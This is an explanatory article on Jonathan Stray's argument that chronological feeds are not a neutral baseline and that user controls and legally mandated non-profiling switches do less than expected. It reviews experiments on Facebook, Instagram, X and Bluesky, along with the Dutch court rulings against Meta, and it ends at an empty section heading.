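# Jonathan Stray on chronological feeds and user controls as remedies for recommender harms

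## How feeds are ranked, and why Stray says chronological order is not neutral

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, such as the posts in a Facebook feed, the videos on YouTube's homepage or the songs on Spotify. People need these filters because platforms carry far more material than anyone could look through. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) note in *How Platform Recommenders Work* that critics have blamed Facebook's algorithms for radicalising users, TikTok's for flooding teenagers with eating-disorder videos and Twitter's for political bias. Two remedies are often proposed. A platform can replace its ranking formula with a chronological feed, which shows posts newest first, usually from accounts the user follows. Or it can offer user controls, which are settings that let people deliberately change what the recommender shows them.

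Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, where he is a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, argues that chronological feeds and user controls do less than their supporters expect. He still wants users to have control, and he does not defend the ranking formulas that most platforms use. He worked as an editor at the Associated Press, developed graphics algorithms for Adobe and taught computer science and journalism at Columbia University, according to his profile at the Knight First Amendment Institute. His most frequent co-authors on feeds are Luke Thorburn, a computer science researcher at King's College London, and Priyanjana Bengani of Columbia's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Thorburn also co-writes the Berkeley centre's blog *Understanding Recommenders*, which has been cited in three US Supreme Court cases, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute.

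### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

Platforms keep the details of their algorithms private, but Thorburn and colleagues pieced together the common design from company blogs, papers by platform employees, press investigations and leaked documents. A platform first removes items that break its rules. From what may be millions of remaining items it picks roughly 500 candidates for a given user. On Facebook and Twitter, at the time of their article, these were mainly recent posts from people and groups the user followed. Machine learning models, trained on past behaviour, then estimate how likely this user is to like, comment on or share each candidate. The platform multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results:

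score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

The recommender sorts the candidates from the highest score to the lowest, then usually adjusts the order for variety, for instance by spacing out posts from the same account. Engagement ranking means ordering items mainly by predicted clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time.

The weights matter as much as the predictions. Suppose a reader has a 10% chance of liking one hypothetical post, a 1% chance of commenting on it and a 1% chance of sharing it, while the chances for a second post are 4%, 5% and 1%. If all three weights are 1, the first post ranks higher, with a score of 0.12 to 0.10. If a like still counts for 1 but a comment counts for 5 and a share for 10, the second ranks higher for the same reader, by 0.39 to 0.25. Real formulas are longer, and some weights are negative, as when a user has asked to see fewer posts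 of a certain kind. They also include terms unrelated to engagement, such as a penalty for posts that look like low-quality news.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that platforms settled on engagement because it gives them feedback on every post, through signals such as clicks and likes. A company may care more about revenue, or about whether people will still be happy with the service next year, but it has no good way to tell how showing one post at one moment affects either goal. Narayanan also reports Instagram's figure that in 2016 users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. When people leave most of a feed unread, the order of the posts largely determines what they see, whether the feed is sorted by date or by score.

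### The case for newest first

The appeal of a chronological feed is easy to understand. A user who scrolls down to the last post they remember has caught up, and no formula has held back a friend's news because it seemed unlikely to earn a click. The platform has no weights to tune for holding attention. Eight of the eleven participants in *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025) liked that network's chronological order for its transparency, and people valued it most when they checked their feeds often. (This is a very small group, and its members were already using a chronological network. One of them still missed having the most relevant posts at the top.)

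Chronological feeds can also benefit people who post. Narayanan points out that creators can work on building a following when reach depends on followers, whereas a change to a ranking formula can wipe out their audience at any time. Daphne Keller, a lawyer who advised Google on content law until 2015, is sceptical of chronological feeds. But she accepts in *Amplification and Its Discontents* (2021) that date order could remove many chances for mischief in how platforms rank posts, along with the benefits of ranking.

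American legislators went further and wrote the idea into a bill, H.R. 2154, the *Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act* (2021), which Representatives Tom Malinowski, Anna Eshoo and others introduced that March. Section 230 of US law shields online services from liability for what their users post. Under the bill, a service with more than ten million monthly users would have lost that shield in certain civil-rights and terrorism lawsuits if it had used an algorithm to rank or recommend material directly relevant to the claim. The bill exempted ordering that is "obvious, understandable, and transparent to a reasonable user", and gave as examples sorting by date, by user rating or number of reviews, alphabetically, at random, and by views or downloads. It also exempted results that a user had specifically searched for.

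The bill died in committee, according to LegiScan, but lawmakers have continued to take its approach. Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly introduced the *Algorithm Accountability Act* (2025), which would impose a duty of care on platforms to prevent foreseeable bodily injury or death from their recommendation algorithms. Like the earlier bill, it exempts chronological sorting, but it no longer exempts alphabetical, random or popularity sorting. California banned personalised feeds for under-16s in September 2026 (Stanciuc, *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s*, 2026). Australia is preparing rules that would let users make a chronological feed their default (Hutchinson, *Australia moves to enable algorithm opt-outs*, 2026). EU law already requires large platforms to offer a non-profiling option.

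### "No neutral baseline"

In a talk on 9 May 2022, *Three Challenges for Recommender Regulation*, Stray showed a slide of the ranking methods that H.R. 2154 exempts and said that none of them was neutral. Ten days later, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) made the argument at length in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?* Measuring an algorithm's effect requires a baseline, an alternative ranking to compare it with, and they claim that no ranking is the natural choice. Chronological order favors some posts over others, as any ranking does.

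Chronological order most clearly favors accounts that post a lot. Suppose a user follows 50 accounts, of which 45 post once a day and five post 20 times. The feed then holds 145 posts a day, and the five busy accounts supply 100 of them, or 69%. If one of the five starts posting 100 times a day, the total rises to 225 and that account supplies 44% of the feed. The share from the 45 quiet accounts drops from 31% to 20%, even though they post as often as before. If the user reads 30 posts a day and posts arrive evenly, the number they read from quiet accounts falls from about nine to six.

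*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a chronological feed in which the visibility of each account a user follows is strictly proportional to how much it posts. There is some sign of this in real feeds too. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared engagement-based and chronological timelines for the same Twitter users and found that news outlets dominated the chronological ones far more. High posting volume is a likely reason, although the comparison does not isolate its effect. Favoring frequent posters may suit someone following a breaking story, but not someone hoping to hear from a cousin who posts twice a month.

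The other methods on the bill's list are no more neutral. Random order favours frequent posters for the same reason as date order, since an account with more posts in the pool is more likely to have one drawn. Alphabetical order favours accounts that choose names beginning with A. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) describes the expected result of ranking by popularity as a rich-get-richer pattern, in which posts that gather early reshares keep newer ones out of view regardless of quality. It describes the opposite fault in newest-first order, where new posts push out older ones, also regardless of quality.

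Stray took his next two points, on spam and on borderline content, from Keller, and he quoted her at length on his slide. A person or a bot can fill a chronological feed by posting near-identical messages every few seconds. Ordinary sharing causes a milder version of the problem. Keller asks what should happen when 50 people she follows all retweet the same post. Showing it 50 times makes the feed miserable, showing it once hides the other 49 retweets, and adding a counter already departs from strict date order. Stray and his co-authors say that chronological rankings have "no defense against spam". That is true of the sorting rule but too strong for a whole platform, since moderators can remove spam before the feed is sorted, and Keller notes that the problem is smaller for users who see only accounts they know and trust. Under chronological sorting alone, the only way to deal with accounts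 that are tiresome but break no platform rules is for the user to unfollow them.

Borderline content is material that nearly breaks a platform's rules. Keller relays Facebook's account that wherever the company draws the line, people post a great deal just short of it, because provocative posts get reactions. Facebook demotes such posts, which a strictly chronological feed would rule out. The evidence is weaker than for posting frequency, because it comes from a company with an interest in keeping its ranking, and Keller says only that there is reason to believe the effect exists. (Meta's later experiment with a chronological feed during the 2020 US election tested more directly what such a feed contains.) The claim also compares chronological order with a ranking that includes demotion. Without demotion, a ranking based on predicted reactions would presumably place the same provocative posts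 higher than chronological order does.

A chronological feed also requires a decision about what to include. This looked simple on Twitter, which had a single list of followed accounts. On Facebook, Stray and colleagues point out, someone has to decide whether the feed includes posts from groups the user has joined, or posts on which friends have commented. Including groups could let one busy neighbourhood group crowd out posts from a user's friends, while excluding them would leave little to read for someone who uses Facebook mainly for its groups. Both feeds would be chronological. The idea mostly doesn't work on YouTube, Spotify or Google News, because a chronological list of every new item would be useless. A platform could list only new items from subscriptions, but it would then no longer help people discover anything beyond what they already follow.

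Past recommendations can influence whom users follow, and therefore what appears in a chronological feed. *The Myth of the Algorithm*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, shows this with a simulation of 100 accounts whose interests all come from the same distribution. For 50 rounds, the ranking gave a few accounts an undeserved boost, and users followed some of the accounts they saw. The essay then compared how often the favoured accounts appeared in the ranked feed and in a chronological one. When the boost continued at a low level, they appeared less often in the ranked feed, as though the ranking were holding them back. This happened because they already had so many followers that they filled the chronological feed. A platform that switched to chronological order would keep any advantages its old recommendations had created, at least until users changed whom they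 followed.

### Amplified compared with what?

The choice of baseline matters for law because several bills have used the word "amplification", for which Stray and colleagues found three main uses. Some speakers mean that an item reached more people than it would have under another design. Others seem to mean only that the platform showed it. A feed has limited room, so showing any item leaves less room for others, and a law against amplification in this sense would come close to a law against the content itself. Still others mean that the user did not ask for the item or cannot tell why it appeared. H.R. 2154's exceptions for transparent sorting and for search follow this last meaning, but people use recommenders partly to find things they did not know to ask for.

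Amplification can be calculated only by comparing a feed with another design, and the best-known attempt comes from Twitter. When the company introduced its personalised timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological one. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group with a sample of users who had the personalised timeline. They defined the reach of a set of tweets as the number of users in a group who encountered at least one of them. Amplification is the reach in the personalised group divided by the reach in the chronological group, adjusted for group size and expressed so that 0% means equal reach and 100% means double.

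They applied the measure to tweets by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six of the seven, the main party on the right gained more from personalisation than the main party on the left. The seventh, Germany, showed no significant difference. In Canada, the figures were 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals; in Britain, they were 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour.

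These measurements are careful, but they depend on how amplification is calculated. When Huszár and colleagues calculated it for each politician separately, they found no significant link with party. The two results are compatible because audiences overlap. In an invented example, two politicians each reach 100 different users on chronological timelines and 200 each on personalised ones, so each politician's amplification is 100%. If the personalised audiences are entirely separate, the pair's joint amplification is also 100%. If they are the same 200 people, the pair reach no more users than before, and their joint amplification is 0%.

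People on the chronological timeline saw tweets that users of the personalised one had shared, so Huszár and colleagues think their figures probably understate the true effect. The personalised timeline also included some tweets from accounts the user did not follow, so some of the measured gap may come from the wider pool of tweets rather than from their order.

Whether a ranking amplified or suppressed an article can depend on the baseline. Suppose a platform's current ranking shows an article to 6% of users. The ranking amplified the article by 50% compared with a chronological feed that would have shown it to 4%, but suppressed it by 25% compared with last year's ranking, which would have shown it to 8%. Both statements are correct. A court deciding whether the platform "amplified" the article would first have to choose a baseline, and it could not make that choice from the data.

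Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *Making Amplification Measurable*, accept this but still try to define amplification. They propose "relative algorithmic amplification", the change in an item's distribution under one algorithm compared with a named alternative, with user behaviour held constant. They prefer comparing several algorithms to treating one as the zero point. Holding behaviour constant is difficult because people respond to a new algorithm, and in some experiments users took three to six months to adapt.

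### What transparency buys, and what the argument proves

Supporters of the chronological feed can stop calling it "neutral" without weakening their case much. The text of H.R. 2154 does not use the word. The bill exempts sorting methods that an ordinary user can understand, and Stray's question about neutrality, though fair for much of the public debate, does not quite address that standard. On this view, a simple rule is better than a secret formula because people can see what it does, whoever benefits.

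Stray and colleagues reply that explaining an algorithm does not explain its outcomes. What spreads on a platform depends on both the rule and the behaviour of many people, who learn the rule and exploit it. They note that the gap between left and right on Twitter may reflect the parties' different social media strategies rather than anything in the code. Their 2023 article gives a clearer example of adaptation. When Facebook reduced the visibility of sensational posts about health and politics, some publishers turned to sensational posts about crime. Chronological order is a transparent rule, but everyone can see that the way to gain reach under it is to post more, as the busy account in the example above does.

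The reply seems right about outcomes across a platform. A regulator who knows that a feed runs newest first still cannot tell whether it will carry more rumours next month. But much of the value of transparency lies elsewhere. The Mastodon users who liked date order wanted to know that they had not missed anything, and they can know that from the rule. Adaptation is not a special weakness of simple rules either. Publishers also adapt to engagement ranking, and outsiders cannot see what that ranking currently favours.

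The argument against neutrality shows that date order is not a neutral baseline for judging other rankings, and that a legislator who exempts it is choosing to favour some speakers over others. It does not show that a chronological feed is worse than engagement ranking, and Stray does not claim that it is. Engagement ranking is no more neutral, and platforms tune it for a purpose many users would not choose. A rule that over-represents frequent posters could still do less harm than one that over-represents whatever makes people angry enough to comment. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) asks in earnest what social media should optimise for if not engagement. At the end of the May 2022 talk, Stray advised regulators to "learn to live without 'neutral' choices". They would then have to say which outcomes they care about and find out by experiment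 which ordering does better on them.

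## What experiments with chronological feeds found

In May 2022, Stray argued that chronological order is not neutral. The best-known test of a chronological feed, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), was published fourteen months later. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, around the US presidential election, the researchers gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed and left the others with the platforms' default ranking. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton University's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

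According to Iyer (2023) in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the team of academics and Meta researchers expected the chronological feed to reduce issue polarization (disagreement over policy) and affective polarization (the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other). The team also expected people using the feed to learn less about the campaign and take less part in politics.

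### Less time, and a different mix of posts

People with chronological feeds used the platforms less. Compared with the average US user, participants who kept the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time per day and those with a chronological feed spent 37% more, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*. The participants were unusually heavy users, and the chronological feed cut their time by about a fifth (1.37 ÷ 1.73 = 0.79). A one-week internal Facebook test from 2018, made public through leaked documents, also found that use fell, by about 3%.

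Some of the time went to other apps, where users could still find engagement-ranked feeds. Iyer reports that time on TikTok rose 36% (2.2 hours over the whole study) and time on YouTube rose 20% (5.6 hours). Joshua Tucker, who co-led the research project, told Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers* that Facebook users with chronological feeds also spent more time on Instagram.

The mix of posts also changed. On Facebook, content from untrustworthy sources, meaning sources that had repeatedly published misinformation, rose by 68.8%. This is a relative change, so its practical size depends on the base rate, the share of the feed that such content made up to begin with. The last column of the table applies each relative change to its base rate.

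| Content | Average share of feed | Change with chronological feed | Approximate resulting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political, Facebook | 13.5% | +15.2% | 15.6% |
| Untrustworthy, Facebook | 2.6% | +68.8% | 4.4% |
| Uncivil, Facebook | 3.2% | −43% | 1.8% |
| Political, Instagram | 5.3% | +4.8% | 5.6% |
| Untrustworthy, Instagram | 1.3% | +22.1% | 1.6% |
| Uncivil, Instagram | 1.6% | no decrease | – |

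On Facebook, the 68.8% rise in untrustworthy content added about 1.8 posts per hundred, while the 15.2% rise in political content added about 2.1, because political posts were more common to start with. People also saw fewer posts overall. If that number fell in proportion to the time they spent there, they saw about a third more untrustworthy posts and fewer than half as many uncivil ones.

These results bear on Keller's point that ranking lets a platform demote bad material. Untrustworthy content rose, as one would expect if Facebook's algorithm had been demoting such sources. Uncivil content fell, which suggests that the algorithm had been promoting rude posts, or at least favouring the kinds of posts in which rudeness is common. Facebook users with chronological feeds also saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The share of content from like-minded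 sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from the opposing side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%.

Guess and colleagues found that these changes had no significant effect on affective polarization, issue polarization, political knowledge or turnout. They suggested that three months may have been too short, and that the result may not hold outside the United States.

Other experiments in the same project altered the feed in different ways, also without measurably changing attitudes. Guess and colleagues removed all reshared posts from some Facebook feeds, which cut political news by more than half and reduced people's knowledge of the news but did not significantly change polarization. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third, with no measurable effect on attitudes. *Untrustworthy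 Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports another experiment from that election, which cut feed exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% and did not measurably change attitudes.

This last result makes the extra untrustworthy content in chronological feeds look less alarming, at least for the average user over a few months. But a small group of users saw most of this content, and effects on them may not show up in an average.

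### Did Meta test the wrong alternatives?

Stray returned to these findings in 2026, after an experiment of his own in which other ranking methods slightly reduced affective polarization. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, he said the Meta studies had most likely found no such effect because they tested different algorithms: chronological feeds, limits on reshares, and more content from the other political side, whether or not it was likely to ease divisions.

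The explanation is plausible. Sorting by date takes no account of what a post is about or how it treats opponents, so there is no particular reason for it to make people like each other more. (His description of the third change is a little loose. When Nyhan and colleagues removed like-minded posts, what replaced them came largely from sources on neither side.)

But Stray's experiment and Meta's also differed in length, year and platforms, any of which could have contributed to the difference in results. That difference is also small, since the reduction Stray and his colleagues found was 0.03 standard deviations, which even a large study can miss. A firmer test would compare chronological order with the rankings Stray prefers in the same experiment.

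Little change was also to be expected because, as Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* argues, surveys of stable attitudes generally do not respond to short-term product changes. The article also objects to using the chronological feed as a baseline because so much depends on which posts it includes, as Stray and colleagues had noted of Facebook. The Meta experiment tested one of several chronological feeds that Facebook could have built.

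### Emergency changes to the comparison feed

The algorithmic feed in the Meta study was also unusual, because the control group had an emergency version of the algorithm for part of the experiment. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that these changes happened during the experiment and that Guess and colleagues did not report them.

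To estimate how much this mattered, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on views of news links. They found that the fraction of news views going to untrustworthy outlets dropped by around 24% in the period from election day, 3 November, to March. They compared this drop with the 40.9% by which untrustworthy content was lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. The 40.9% figure is equivalent to the 68.8% rise from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, since 1 ÷ 1.688 is about 0.59.

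As a rough calculation, suppose the emergency changes lowered the algorithm's share of untrustworthy content by 24% throughout the experiment. Without them, that share would have been about 3.4% of the Facebook feed instead of 2.6%. The chronological feed's 4.4% would then be about 28% higher than the algorithm's share, rather than 69% higher as in the original finding.

The true correction could be smaller, because only about 50 of the experiment's 90 days came after the election. It could also be larger, because a surge of election rumours may have hidden part of the drop. The two studies also define untrustworthy sources differently. On present evidence, the critique reduces the finding considerably but does not reverse it.

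The changes may also have affected the result on polarization. If Meta made the ordinary feed calmer than usual, the experiment would have understated how much the normal algorithm divides people. Bagchi and colleagues say the changes may have influenced other results, but they do not test this. They also conclude that an algorithm can reduce misinformation when a company sets it up to do so, but that nothing guarantees the company will keep it that way. This conclusion is close to Stray's view of ranking.

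The dispute has since widened to Meta's part in the research. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, the academics had the final say over the papers' content, and Meta could reject a design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds. Iyer quotes Michael Wagner, whose job was to evaluate the collaboration, as calling the studies rigorous but saying that Meta "set the agenda". In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025), González-Bailón and Lazer, two of the project's academics, rejected the charge that such research had let industry partners control how variables were coded. Their critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that none of the original publications had explicitly mentioned the emergency changes.

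### Switching the algorithm on

Researchers working without the platform's help found political effects on X (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). X let people choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, and in the summer of 2023 the researchers paid US users to stay on one of the two, picked at random, for about seven weeks. They had asked participants beforehand which feed they normally used, so they could study the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one. About half of each group switched feeds.

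Switching it on moved opinions in a conservative direction. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable
- 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

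The shift was 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes, although that part of the sample was three times as large. Neither change influenced affective polarization or partisanship, which agrees with the Meta study.

To find the cause, Gauthier and colleagues examined what people saw and whom they followed. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations, which supplied 11% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 27% in the chronological one. People who switched the algorithm on were more likely to start following conservative activists. Afterwards, the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in their chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. People who switched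 the algorithm off kept following the accounts they had found through it. The Knight Institute's simulation had shown how a chronological feed can inherit the effects of earlier recommendations in this way, and this experiment found the same effect among real users.

The same mechanism could explain why changing people's Facebook feeds did so little in 2020. Gauthier and colleagues point out that leaving Facebook, which also cuts people off from the accounts they follow, did reduce political polarization in a 2018 experiment. The 2020 evidence on leaving is weaker. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) had some users deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the vote. Self-reported net votes for Trump fell, but not by enough to meet the significance threshold set in advance.

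The X experiment also has limits. People on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, such as a stronger wish for control. Most participants self-reported whether they had stuck to their assigned feed. The effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents, and the finding comes from one platform under one owner. Whether a shift toward conservative views is a harm is a political judgement. The wider concern is that a company's ranking moved its users' opinions at all, which would be just as serious if they had moved to the left.

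The result partly supports chronological feeds. People who stayed on one avoided the shift, but for people who had already used the algorithm, going back to date order did not measurably undo it within seven weeks. A chronological default might therefore do more for someone opening a first account than for someone who has followed the algorithm's suggestions for years.

### Contentious posts

The evidence on the tone of posts is more consistent and mostly favours chronological order. On Facebook, uncivil content fell by 43% with a chronological feed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* compared Twitter timelines for 806 users in February 2023 and also found the algorithm's selection more divisive than the chronological one.

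A later experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network, found the same pattern. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady and colleagues, 2026) covers eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. It is a registered report, which means that referees reviewed the plan before the study began. Engagement ranking amplified political posts that were toxic, or emotional and moralising about opposing groups. Chronological feeds showed less of this material.

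These findings are evidence against dismissing chronological feeds outright. Compared with engagement ranking, chronological feeds showed people less hostile material on Facebook, Twitter and Bluesky, and on X they avoided a shift in opinion that users had not asked for. Stray does not dismiss chronological feeds, but a reader who knew only his argument about neutrality could miss these differences. The main finding against chronological feeds is that they showed people more untrustworthy content on Facebook and Instagram, though the increase on Facebook was probably smaller than first reported.

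The Bluesky experiment also shows why Stray wants options beyond these two. Brady and colleagues tested an algorithm redesigned to reduce the influence of the loudest users (Kellogg Insight, *Can we take the doom out of scrolling?*). It cut people's exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable, according to Northwestern University (2026). A chronological feed cannot reduce the loudest users' influence, because it gives the most space to whoever posts most often.

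### Changing one feed or everyone's

In the Meta and X experiments, researchers changed only selected users' feeds, whereas a law requiring chronological feeds would change everyone's. If a platform switches one user in a thousand to a chronological feed, a switched user with 200 friends will have, on average, only 0.2 friends who also switched. The other friends still find posts through the algorithm, and the posts they share reach the chronological feed, as in the Twitter study by Huszár and colleagues. Guess and colleagues named this as a possible reason for their null result on polarization.

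Creators have no reason to adapt to such an experiment either. A publisher that gains readers by provoking people will go on doing so while 99.9% of its audience has a ranked feed. If everyone's feed were chronological, provoking people would add less to a publisher's reach, and posting often would add more. Divisive posts might become rarer across the platform, or feeds might fill with repetitive ones. An experiment on scattered individuals cannot show which effect would be larger. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more generally that randomised trials suit outcomes each person experiences separately, but are poorly suited to outcomes such as the polarization of a society.

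Stray reasons similarly about his own experiment. He expects larger benefits if a platform adopts the rankings he tested, partly because less polarized people share less polarizing material and creators would change what they make. Supporters of chronological feeds can make the same argument. The Meta study found that three months of chronological feeds did not measurably depolarize individual users, but it did not test what would happen if chronological ranking also applied to their friends and favourite publishers.

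California's ban on personalised feeds for under-16s could provide some of the missing evidence, since it would change the feeds of whole groups of school friends at once. Researchers could compare those teenagers with others in states that have no such law. Researchers would learn less about creators, because most of a creator's audience would still have ranked feeds.

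## Why user controls and opt-out switches fall short

User controls let each person choose how their feed works, whereas a law requiring chronological feeds would set one ranking for everyone. Stray supports such controls in principle. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, he and his colleagues list control among the values a recommender system should serve. By control they mean that people can select what they see and how much the platform personalises it, and can understand how the selection works. But they also report that most of the controls platforms offer are used by no more than a few percent of users.

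### From a setting to its effect

A control changes a feed only if the user knows it exists, understands it, uses it and gets the intended result. People drop out at every stage, so the losses multiply. If half of a platform's users know about a setting, half of those understand it, and a fifth of those use it, only 5% of users change anything. Low use is therefore weak evidence that people are content with their feeds.

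Some people do not know that an algorithm selects the posts they see, according to earlier work reviewed by Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) in *Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds*. They also describe a study in which some Facebook users never looked for a setting that would have made a change they wanted, because they assumed the change was impossible. Telling people about settings is not enough either. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which Facebook users were shown the available settings. They were glad to learn about them but declined to change most of them.

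Many settings are also hard to interpret. Stray and colleagues give the example of an instruction to show less about football. It is unclear whether this covers a political protest by players, how much less football the user will see, and whether the change lasts for one session or permanently.

Then the platform has to do what the user asked. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* relates a case from a 2023 report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group. A Facebook user with health anxiety asked for "less of this" more than 100 times, and Facebook went on showing them distressing medical content. (Platforms may sometimes have good reason to refuse a request. Stray and his co-authors ask whether a platform that can infer an eating disorder should keep showing dieting videos to someone who wants them, and they leave the question open.)

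Users may not notice when a control works, which gives them little reason to use it again. In a 2021 study that Stray and his co-authors cite, Loecherbach and colleagues let people adjust how diverse the items in their feed were. The diversity people perceived did not correlate with the actual diversity of their feed.

### Satisfied with a slider that did nothing

Users can also be satisfied with controls that do nothing. In 2018, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues gave people a Twitter feed with a slider that supposedly adjusted how popular the posts were but actually shuffled them at random. People with this placebo slider rated their satisfaction about one point higher, on a seven-point scale, than people with no slider. Stray and his co-authors cite the result as a warning that people can feel in control without having control. If the result held generally, a platform could please its users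 without giving them any real control.

The later experiment by Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues makes this look less likely. In it, 762 US adults browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had no setting, some had a working popularity slider, and some had a slider that only shuffled the posts. The largest estimated gap in satisfaction between any two groups was only about 0.13 points on the same seven-point scale. Follow-up tests with regular Twitter users also found little effect.

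The results may differ because the 2018 participants saw only ten posts at a time. Moving the slider showed them more posts, which is a benefit even when the posts are random. People in the later study could see more by scrolling.

The placebo effect therefore seems to be small, but the warning still partly holds. In the main experiment, people who used the fake slider felt about as much in control as people who used the real one. A regulator cannot tell whether a control works by asking users if they feel in control, and has to check what the control does to the feed.

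In the main experiment, about 30% of people given a slider moved it, and in the follow-up tests more than 60% did. Both figures are far above a few percent, which suggests that putting a control next to the feed helps. But these people were taking part in a study and had a new slider in front of them for one minute, and most people in the main experiment still left it alone.

### Switches required by law

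Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, must offer a non-profiling option for each of their recommender systems. In the United States, the proposed Filter Bubble Transparency Act would similarly make large platforms let users switch easily between "opaque" algorithms, which draw on a user's history, location and engagement, and "input-transparent" ones, which ignore what the platform has inferred about the user (Diab, 2024, *The Case for Mandating Finer-Grained Control Over Social Media Algorithms*).

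Neither measure sets many requirements for what the alternative feed should contain. Diab cites the journalist Adi Robertson's criticism that the American bill would not require a chronological feed or stop companies from serving inflammatory posts. A platform could presumably comply by showing everyone the same list of its most popular posts.

Stray and colleagues had a different objection to the European rule, based on a draft. The draft took its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, where the term covers the automated evaluation of a person's preferences and interests. A strict reading might rule out even Twitter's old chronological timeline, because the list of accounts someone follows reveals their interests. The final wording of Article 38, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, still refers to that definition,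 so legislators left the ambiguity in place. It has mattered less in practice than it might have. A Dutch court that enforced the rule in 2025 treated a chronological feed as one kind of non-profiling option.

Stray and his co-authors suggested requiring platforms to offer a feed personalised only by what users explicitly choose. The platform could use the accounts someone follows or the topics they select, but not their clicks or viewing time. This would permit a feed of followed accounts, and it could also work on YouTube and Spotify, where a chronological feed mostly does not.

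However, the line between explicit and implicit is not sharp. A "like" is deliberate, but people may mean it as a greeting to a friend rather than an instruction to the recommender. The option would also serve people well only if they made some choices, so low use would limit it too.

### The Dutch ruling on Meta

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta in 2025 over the non-profiling feeds on Facebook and Instagram. Meta offered these feeds, but they were hard to find, and the apps went back to a profiled feed at the start of every session. On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that this broke the Digital Services Act. Fabbri recounts in *Ineffective by design* (2026) that the judges held that making people choose again each time leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. They ordered Meta to make the option directly and easily accessible, and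 to keep users' choice when they move around the app or close it.

The case was urgent because of the Dutch election on 29 October, and the court gave Meta two weeks to comply. On 28 October, the day before the vote, the appeal court suspended enforcement until the end of the year. Meta said it made the changes on 6 January 2026, although about 4% of users would not see them until mid-March.

In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders in March 2026 and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach that limit after 100 days of disobeying the orders. Bits of Freedom had asked for a limit of €100 million.

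The judges also had to decide whether users could find the switch. In parts of Instagram it sits behind a small "v" beside the words "For You", which Bits of Freedom thought too obscure. The court found it sufficiently plausible that people recognise the symbol as a drop-down menu. The court may well be right, but research on awareness gives reason for caution, and a simple user test would have been better evidence. Bits of Freedom also complained that the non-profiling feed lacked some essential functions. The courts did not rule on this because the group had not based a claim on it.

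Meta still disputes that it broke the law. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company would challenge the ruling in full proceedings, and it has also taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. In August 2026, Bits of Freedom reported in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* that Meta now appeared to be following all the orders. The group needed months of testing to establish this, partly because Meta shows different versions of its apps to different users.

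The orders cover only users in the Netherlands. They remove two obstacles, the hidden menu and the automatic reset, but they cannot make people want to use the switch. It is also unclear how many people use it. Fabbri points out that in August 2025 the European Commission was still looking for contractors to help it learn, among other things, how often users switch to a non-profiling feed.

### What a rarely used switch is good for

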